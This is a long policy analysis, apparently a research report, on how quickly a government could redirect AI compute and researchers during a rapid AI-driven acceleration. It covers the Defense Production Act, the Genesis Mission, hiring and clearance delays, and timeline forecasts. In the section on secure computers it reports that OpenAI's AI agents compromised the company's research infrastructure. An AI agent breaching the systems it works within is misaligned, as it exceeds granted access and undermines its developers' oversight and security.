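Officials could get access to a model that the company already offers to customers in a matter of hours, because they need little more than a login. Setting up a new training run, in which thousands of chips work together to produce a model, probably takes days or weeks, because engineers may have to adapt their software to a different make of chip. Secret work would take longer if the owner had to isolate the site and its staff needed clearance.

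The owner of a finished data center can already switch its chips to a new user, even a competitor. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

A data center's owner would lose revenue as soon as a state redirected its computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, redirecting one gigawatt would cost the owner about $2 billion a month in revenue, which would be a good reason to refuse or demand payment.

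### What the Defense Production Act allows

If the owner of the computing power refused to redirect it, the US government's main tool would be the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two powers that go further than priority for government orders: the government can require a company to accept and carry out a contract, and its allocation power lets it decide how materials, services and facilities are distributed.

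The priority power is well established, and officials use it regularly, including for software. Renting out chips is a cloud company's ordinary business, so a priority order for cloud time would probably be legally sound. An order to hand over whole data centers for months would depend on the allocation power, which governments have barely used since the Korean War.

Courts have not settled whether the government can demand something that a company does not normally sell. Some agencies think it can, but the law does not clearly authorize this, and by default the regulations let companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply. Forcing a company to retrain a model would be especially hard to defend and could also raise free-speech objections.

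The Biden administration used a milder part of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an order that the government has since rescinded. In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to go much further. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to make it adapt the model to military needs.

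The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act as leverage to get the chip designer Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Pentagon said that the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Act gives the president no power over a company's personnel. But an official told the Post that the government could use it to force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military projects (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*).

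None of these episodes involved an order to hand over compute. The government used the law in more familiar ways in 2026, to increase weapon supplies after the war with Iran and to fund energy projects, including a gas pipeline.

A threat may be enough to get a company to comply. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order would obey under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. The legal step could therefore take days instead of the 45 months Roosevelt took to settle who controlled war production, but courts can sometimes suspend an order just as quickly.

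The law is also temporary. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that it would expire in September, but *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gives the date as December, so Congress seems to have extended it by only a few months.

### Pooling data centers and the Genesis Mission

Pooling is easiest when each site can work separately, for example by testing different ideas or running copies of the same model. Spreading one training run across several sites is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results, and links between cities are much slower than those inside a building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that companies may increasingly do this anyway, because no single site can get enough power. Google already leads in this, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. But Google controls its own sites, whereas a government would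 have to combine several companies' chips, software and security rules.

The closest government precedent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for AI research from the national laboratories' computers and data, with help from companies. The deadlines below come from the House Republican Policy Committee and the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

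| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | List available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan for more |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review the capabilities of robotic laboratories |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific challenge |

The Energy Department showed the Genesis Mission platform on July 22, 30 days before the last deadline. The demonstration was a recorded video and came after several delays, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The 278 research teams that had won awards were still waiting for access. The department met the deadline for a demonstration, but a video is weak evidence that the platform was ready for use.

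An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that giving every partner a single login was a technical and administrative problem that staff had worked on for several months. Cloud companies have more experience with such systems and might do this faster. But they are competitors with trade secrets to protect, whereas the national laboratories all belong to one department. The table at the start of the section therefore allows months for pooling even after the owners agree.

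### Building new capacity

New data centers can go up quickly. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024. Berg and Ho note in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project.

| Project or equipment | Start event | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Construction begins | Data center running | 4 |
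| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Work begins | First 147 megawatts switched on | 13 |
| Typical large US data center | Project approval | First chips running | 24 |
| Typical large German data center | Project approval | First chips running | 42 |
| Switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits | Order | Delivery | 10–18 |
| Power transformer | Order | Delivery | 29–33 |
| Power for a US data center, national average | Developer's request | Power available | 48 |
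| Power plant of more than 3 gigawatts | Construction begins | Plant running | About 60 |

The figures for Abilene and for typical data centers come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who leave out early planning and land permits. The average wait for power comes from Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026). This average can be longer than the time to finish a whole data center because some developers generate power on site and many choose states where approval is quick. The figures for transformer and switchgear waits are less certain because they come from a vendor's blog, Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*.

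Growth after the first phase can be fast too. Abilene, which OpenAI uses, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running more than 200 megawatts of them by December. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached 824 megawatts in November 2026, at a total cost of $31.2 billion. That is about one doubling every five or six months.

Companies already have strong financial reasons to build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million over its lifetime, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A government could do little to speed up construction by offering more money, but it could speed up permits, provide land, or use priority orders to move a project up the queue for transformers and gas turbines. Federal help might not overcome local resistance. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of OpenAI's Stargate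 sites is under way, has banned new data centers.

Government involvement does not guarantee speed. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI computing sites. A year later it had not issued the formal call for proposals, and nobody had started building.

Priority orders would help less with chips. Even an existing factory needs months to make an advanced chip, and a new factory takes years to build, so at first an order could only divert chips that other customers were expecting. Builders usually install a data center's chips last, which gives a government some time to find chips while the rest of the site is finished.

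### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). In "The Project," part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at an AI company, predicts that a government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defense contracts, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks only a government could protect such powerful technology from foreign spies and keep it under a legitimate chain of command.

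CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army play a supporting role by speeding up contracts, sending reserve engineers to help build data centers and power plants, and guarding the finished sites. These measures might ease a shortage of construction workers, but they would not increase the supply of electrical transformers.

Others think the comparison is a poor guide. Li (2025), in *America’s Genesis Mission*, argues that the Manhattan Project could concentrate on one engineering goal in secret, while AI spreads through the whole economy and advances in many places at once. Li, who works at a Chinese research institute, also doubts that agencies, universities and rival companies will readily share their data. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

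Li's objection is a strong argument against the idea that a government could monopolize AI for long. It matters less for a single large training run, which has a clear goal and mostly needs chips, power and skilled staff.

### Could a national project reach 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027?

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2×10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times as many operations as the largest run at the time used, and 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. They thought this would put the growth in the size of training runs about two years ahead of schedule.

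The calculation multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time. With 27 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days (8.64×10⁶ seconds), the total is

27×10⁶ × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 1.9×10²⁹.

Berg and Ho estimated the number of chips by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales. They also made an estimate from a budget of $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP that NASA received at its Apollo peak, and got 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. Both estimates assume strong political support and that nearly all the money or chips would go to one project.

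| | Assumption for the end of 2027 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $244 billion | About $670 billion by the largest US technology companies |
| Chips in the United States, in H100 equivalents | 27 million | About 15 million in March |
| Power for 27 million H100 equivalents | 7.4 gigawatts | About 22 gigawatts at Abilene's ratio |
| Largest single site | 7.4 gigawatts | About 1 gigawatt in November |
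| Control | One project | Several competing companies |

*Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, puts the world total at 20.2 million chips. The estimate of 15 million for the United States assumes that the country still had three-quarters of that total. If capacity kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the United States passed 27 million chips before the end of 2026, a year earlier than Berg and Ho assumed.

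Berg and Ho's power estimate was much too low. Abilene's 824 megawatts supply the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s, or about 810 watts each, so 27 million would need about 22 gigawatts before cooling. Berg and Ho appear to have cut the power to 40 percent because the chips achieve only 40 percent of their full speed. But a busy chip draws most of its power even when it spends much of its time waiting for data. Without that cut, their estimate would have been 18.5 gigawatts.

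The United States may have enough power in total, but it will be spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The largest in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months, and at that pace it would reach only about 2.7 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

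A run of this size at a single site by the end of 2027 therefore looks infeasible. A run spread over dozens of sites is still conceivable, but it would use most of the country's AI chips for more than three months. Berg and Ho also warn that engineers have to do smaller test runs first, which take time even when chips are plentiful.

Private companies have already spent far more than Berg and Ho wanted a national project to spend. The main thing left for the government to do would be to pool the chips, which they thought would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move it about a year ahead. This gain is smaller than the two years in their headline estimate, but it requires no new factories.

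### How far the wartime comparison holds

A government could redirect compute much faster than Roosevelt redirected the car industry, because a data center, unlike most car plants, can keep its machines and change only its software. The government would also deal with far fewer firms than the War Production Board did, since an agreement with five companies could cover most of the world's AI compute. But it would have few alternatives if one of those companies performed badly, as the Army found with General Dynamics and its shell factory.

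Expanding the total supply of AI computing power would be harder than expanding war production was in 1940, when the United States had millions of unemployed workers and could shut down large civilian industries. AI companies are already building at the scale of a mobilization. The largest technology firms planned to spend $670 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure and puts investment in AI computing at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected the five largest cloud companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow later in the year, so they may have limited room to spend more on their own.

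A government could still borrow more than any company, and 2 percent of GDP is small by the standards of a world war. But the government would have to compete for chips, transformers and electricians with companies already trying to get them, so large purchases might raise prices more than output for the first year or two.

Chip supply is a greater weakness because the most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could cut off new chips just as it gave the government a reason to mobilize. The United States would then have to rely mostly on the chips it already had. In 1942, by contrast, American car and steel plants were out of the enemy's reach.

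Redirecting those chips would also affect civilians sooner than the 1942 ban on new cars did. Americans could keep driving their old cars, but a business that rents computing power loses it as soon as the owner gives the chips to someone else. The government could limit the damage by taking chips from AI training first and leaving those that run online services. But it would then get less computing power, and the companies that lost their training runs would be those whose help it needed most.

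## How quickly a state could redirect AI researchers

Researchers can resign, refuse to move or fail a background check. If the US government hired AI researchers into its own laboratory, the first would probably start work 4 to 14 months after the decision. If it left them at their companies and paid for their work by contract, they could start within about two months.

### How many researchers there are

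Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff doubled about every eight months, as fast on average as the Radiation Laboratory's did during the war.

Many of these people sell or support the company's products. If between a quarter and a half of them do research or build the systems that research depends on, Anthropic has roughly 1,300 to 2,700 researchers and engineers of this kind. If OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each have about as many, the five companies together employ between 7,000 and 13,000. Both assumptions are guesses. A government project with as many scientists and engineers as the Radiation Laboratory had in 1945 would need 9 to 18 percent of that total. Far fewer people, probably only hundreds, have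 led a very large training run.

AI researchers would be easier to find than physicists were in 1940, because a handful of employers already know who they are. States other than the United States have far fewer to call on. OpenAI's UK arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If the British government wanted their help, it would need the cooperation of the American parent company.

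### Tech Force and the Army's executives

The Trump administration launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring 1,000 technology workers, most of them early in their careers, into federal agencies for two years. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, screens the candidates and passes their names to agencies.

| Event | Date | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies receive the first lists of candidates | March 2026 | 3 |
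| About 200 people hired, 10 of them at work | Late May 2026 | 5 |
| About 60 at work | June 2026 | 6 |
| About 500 at work | November 2026 | 11 |

Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) gives the date of the first lists, and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the November figure. Candidates were plentiful. By mid-April the office was offering agencies more than 700 names, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026), but only about ten people had started work six weeks later.

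Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that the office's director, Scott Kupor, called federal hiring a "heavyweight process" that is slower than the private sector's. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that bringing people in took a long time even after Tech Force had found them. Another official wrote online that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave.

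Tech Force was still larger than earlier efforts. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year. But the government had lost more than 16,500 information technology workers since Trump took office, so 500 recruits replaced about 3 percent of them. Most of the recruits were junior engineers who would modernize agencies' systems. Their recruitment is a reasonable guide to how long federal hiring takes, but it offers little evidence about whether leading AI researchers would apply.

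The Army recruited senior people and asked for much less of their time. On June 13, 2025, it swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists them as the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that three more executives joined in June 2026, after the Army had cut about a year from its process for commissioning civilians.

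Members of Detachment 201 keep their civilian jobs. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the first group advised the Army on issues such as munitions supply chain data. The Executive Brief's *Cloudflare, Facebook AI Research, and Sutter Hill execs join Det 201* puts their minimum service at 112 hours. If that is a yearly minimum, the seven officers owe the Army a combined 784 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. The unit gives generals access to expert advice, but it has not moved a research team into government.

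### Security clearance

Company employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs.

| Step | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation, when the applicant submits the forms | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication, when officials decide the case | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

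Official figures can make the clearance process look four times as fast as it is. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, but that figure covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, congressional auditors found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

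The council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted start work before the process ends, after a preliminary decision. This estimate is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data. Officials base the preliminary decision on the forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The council's target is for them to make it within 45 days in most high-risk cases by the end of fiscal 2028. A preliminary decision may not be enough for the most secret work.

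In an emergency, the government could process AI researchers' clearances first. More than 152,000 investigations were pending in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, so another 5,000 would add only about 3 percent. Researchers who already have a clearance could move much sooner, since the Department of War takes about two days to accept someone another part of the department has already vetted. Clearing several hundred researchers before an emergency would provide a head start at little expense, much like the educational orders of the 1930s.

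### Access to secure computers

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how long it takes to move AI research onto more secure systems. On July 20, after learning that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) on the latest models meant for release, while teams adapted their work to the new environment.

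Two weeks is close to a best case, because OpenAI's own engineers were changing a system they knew. If no suitable classified network existed, preparing one would probably take several months. Engineers would have to install separate hardware and copy in the models and data, and security officials would have to approve the network.

Tighter security can also push researchers toward other work. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work that OpenAI tracked, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. If a government classified an urgent project, its researchers might likewise shift to projects that were easier to run.

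### Pay and shares

Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.2 million a year for each of the 5,300 people it had that September. The true average was probably higher because the company had fewer employees earlier in the year. OpenAI's UK arm spent about £2.3 million per employee in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year.

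The government could afford to match private pay. At $1.2 million each, a thousand researchers would cost $1.2 billion a year, less than one month's earnings from a gigawatt of computing power. The obstacle is the government's pay rules. Congress could waive them, or the government could avoid them by paying a contractor, which sets its own salaries.

A state would find it harder to replace researchers' shares than their salaries. Anthropic's half-yearly personnel expenses rose by roughly $2.6 billion between 2025 and 2026, and about $1.9 billion of that increase was stock. Companies usually release share awards over several years, and employees who leave early lose the rest. The wartime physicists had no comparable reason to stay, since a professor on leave still had a job to return to.

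Tech Force has partly solved this problem for managers by letting them take unpaid leave from their companies and keep the shares they have earned but not yet received, an arrangement the Justice Department approved. In late May 2026, almost six months after the program's launch, about 15 people were in line for these posts and the first was about to start. But an official who still has a stake in an AI company may influence decisions that affect its value, and this conflict of interest is more serious in more powerful posts.

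Large payouts may also make some researchers easier to recruit. In February 2026, Anthropic launched an offer that let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, according to the investment research firm Sacra. People who have already sold enough shares to live on can afford to take a government salary if they believe in the work.

### Government laboratory or contract?

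The table gives rough estimates for the two designs, based on the evidence above and the wartime laboratories. The estimates cover the time from the government's decision to act until the first researchers start work.

| Step | New government laboratory | Contract with existing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit people or reach an agreement | 3–6 months | 1–4 weeks |
| Vetting before work starts | 1–2 months for a preliminary decision, 8 for full clearance | None for unclassified work |
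| Secure computers | Several months, during recruitment and vetting | 2–4 weeks |
| Total | 4–14 months | 3–8 weeks |

A contract is faster mainly because the contractor already has a team, tools and a payroll, as many of OSRD's contractors did. If the work had to be secret from the first day, the contract would lose much of this advantage, because the company's researchers would need the same clearances.

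CSIS makes a related argument for relying on companies, because it expects AI progress to come mostly from refining known methods and getting more chips, which takes a network of firms more than a group of secluded scientists. This view may underestimate the value of a few exceptional researchers, but those researchers would also lose time if they had to rebuild their tools elsewhere.

Forecasters also think a government laboratory is unlikely. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming it appears in the United States by 2035. They gave a 34 percent chance to a project led by the US government:

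| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalized company | 4% |
| Company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Participants expected the government to prefer less coercive arrangements, partly because these would let it draw on more private talent. The total probability is very uncertain, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent, and the sample was only eleven people. Still, participants assigned two-thirds of that probability to arrangements that leave the researchers largely under private control.

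The main weakness of a contract is that the government has little control over who does the work. A company can assign its second-best people to the government's problem and keep its best on its own products. The government also needs experts who can judge the work, and Tech Force's junior recruits could not easily fill that role.

The Radiation Laboratory worked under contract but gathered staff from many institutions in one place. A consortium could do the same with researchers on leave from several AI companies. It would take longer to start than separate contracts with each company, because rivals would have to agree on what their employees could share, but it could put the best people from each company on one team.

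### Foreign nationals, dissent and AI agents

Many AI researchers at American companies are foreign nationals, who normally cannot get a US security clearance. The 243-day average therefore does not apply to them, and a secret laboratory might have to do without them. Work visas usually tie a person to one employer, which adds to the delay. A contractor could keep foreign researchers on unclassified tasks, but this might split a team whose members depend on one another. The government can make exceptions, as it did for Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his group achieved the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942.

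Researchers also disagree about what a crash program should do. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Someone with those views might refuse to help speed up AI but volunteer for an emergency effort to make it safer. The lead time therefore depends on the program's purpose, which was not the case for most physicists once the United States was at war with Germany and Japan.

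Compulsion would not solve this problem. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can force a company to accept an order, but the company's researchers can still resign. During the Second World War, the Army could order drafted technicians to Los Alamos, but the United States has not drafted anyone since 1973.

AI systems already do part of the research, and this is the difference most likely to shorten the lead time. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A government that gained access to these agents could add more as quickly as it found chips to run them, without recruiting anyone. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth more than $600 a day at the company's public prices. At that rate, agents for a thousand researchers would cost only about $0.6 million a day.

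The ratio measures how long agents run, so it does not mean they do three-quarters of the useful work. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents can take on some of the junior roles that the wartime laboratories struggled to fill, but they make experienced researchers even more valuable, and those researchers are the hardest to move.

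AI agents also strengthen the case for contracting with a company instead of hiring its researchers. A researcher who moves to a government laboratory loses access to the company's agents, internal code and data unless the government can obtain those too. OpenAI says it has built an AI system equivalent to a research intern and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, getting a company's models onto secure government computers may matter more than hiring its staff.

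## Mobilization lead times set against the speed of AI progress

Whether a government could mobilize in time depends on how long an intelligence explosion would last. Estimates range from a few months to many years. Most start when AI can do all the coding or research at an AI company and end at superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

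The newest measurement of the speed of AI progress is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

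The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's abilities depend on software and on training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software in turn takes both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally,

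pace of software progress = √(labor × experiment compute),

so with the same chips, labor has to rise by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, which leads Cotra to a rough estimate of tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The same formula helps explain why skeptics expect chips to limit the pace. A hundredfold increase in labor would speed up software progress only tenfold if the number of chips stayed the same. The limit is tighter if researchers cannot replace experiments with more thinking. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and coding and four for running experiments. AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster. AI could partly get around this limit by choosing better experiments, so the speedup depends heavily on how good its scientific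 judgment becomes.

METR is now confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. This weakens a doubt raised in the spring of 2026, when Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might simply have made an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. But not all acceleration comes from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

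### Estimates from months to years

| Estimate | Start event | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's simple extrapolation | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a year |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Under a year |
| *AI 2027* at 65 percent of its original pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About 18 months |

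Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, and Davidson's model assumes that better software can sustain it without more chips. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch its final phase from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75 percent.

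The group's forecasts have moved quickly since then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report, which they read as showing that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, a speedup of that size had less than a 4 percent chance under their own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

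The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives reasons to doubt both extremes. A very short explosion is less likely because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also sees a 25 percent chance that, because of unknown bottlenecks, the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take at least six months. He thinks the step is quite unlikely to take more than five years, because AI would also speed up chip design and production. Someone who expects factories to respond slowly would find more than five years easier to believe.

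### Three cases

The table compares accelerations of 6 months, 18 months and 5 years. It assumes that the warning comes on the first day, that the government starts every step at once, that companies and researchers cooperate, and that AI does not shorten any step. The lead times are near the middle or upper end of the ranges for redirecting compute and researchers, except for the four years for a chip plant, which is a rough assumption.

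| Step | Lead time (months) | Months left in a 6-month acceleration | Months left in an 18-month acceleration | Months left in a 5-year acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassign running chips | 1 | 5 | 17 | 59 |
| Start work under contract with existing research teams | 2 | 4 | 16 | 58 |
| Pool data centers for one training run | 8 | Too late | 10 | 52 |
| Bring the first researchers into a government laboratory | 9 | Too late | 9 | 51 |
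| Build a large data center | 24 | Too late | Too late | 36 |
| Build a chip plant | 48 | Too late | Too late | 12 |

In the shortest case, a government could use only existing chips and research teams, with one small exception. A data center built as exceptionally fast as Colossus 1 would be ready with two months left, but someone would have to give up the chips to fill it. In the 18-month case, the government could assemble its own team and run one large training project, but would still depend on existing data centers. It could add much capacity only in the five-year case, and even then a new chip plant would have just a year to make chips, which would still need to be installed.

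The assumption about the warning is probably too generous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published it on November 5, almost four months later. In the 6-month case, a four-month delay would leave one month to use reassigned chips, and contractors would start work on the last day. In the 18-month case, the government laboratory would have five months instead of nine. The five-year case would hardly change.

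### Would governments be too late?

Participants in the workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* thought that rapid progress might prevent the government from launching a successful project in time. Unlike Sputnik, which was public knowledge at once, a tenfold speedup in research from AI might begin without attracting much attention. Confirming it would require comparing ten weeks of unaided research with one week of research using the AI, and according to the report, nobody may ever run such a test.

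The government also depends on AI companies for much of its warning. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies. METR could examine Anthropic's data because the company invited it.

New laws may also take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast AI models' abilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and the 18 months ran from then, those measures would start in July 2028, when an 18-month acceleration that began on the day of passage would already be over.

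The delay does not apply to the draft's emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could issue almost immediately to halt development. Similarly, in 1942 banning new cars took weeks, while metal rationing took much longer to organize. A government can also act faster without a new law. In early December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force gave the leading AI developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

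The workshop's forecast of a 34 percent chance of a government-led project counts only projects in which the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. It excludes cases where the government takes over a model that a company has already built. A government could therefore be too late to lead the project but still in time to control how the company used the model. That control would be less valuable if others already had copies, and Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training methods and perhaps the model itself.

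### Reasons a late start might be enough

A government could influence a short acceleration in AI progress without building new factories. The shorter the acceleration, the more its outcome depends on chips that are already running, which are the resource a state can redirect fastest. Stopping dangerous work would take even less, since a halt requires no new software, staff or data center. A government is most likely to fall short on the legal power to act and the expertise to decide what to do with the chips.

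Physical bottlenecks would also slow the companies. If AI research needs many more chips for experiments, the shortages that delay a government's data centers would delay the acceleration too. The government would then have more time, so the long lead times for data centers would matter less. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

AI could also speed up mobilization by drafting contracts, checking security forms and designing buildings, but only where those steps are on the critical path. In the hypothetical radio factory, the first article appeared after 22 months. If AI finished the design instantly, the machine tools would arrive after 10 months, but the building would still take 12, so the total would fall only to 20. Cutting the initial wait for authority and money from four months to one would save another three months. AI can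 prepare a decision in minutes, but elected officials, courts and investigators may still want weeks to consider it.

### The industrial explosion

Larger cuts in lead times would require AI to speed up physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen through a feedback loop in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and are less confident than usual in its conclusions. They expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new model at once but needs years to make millions of robots.

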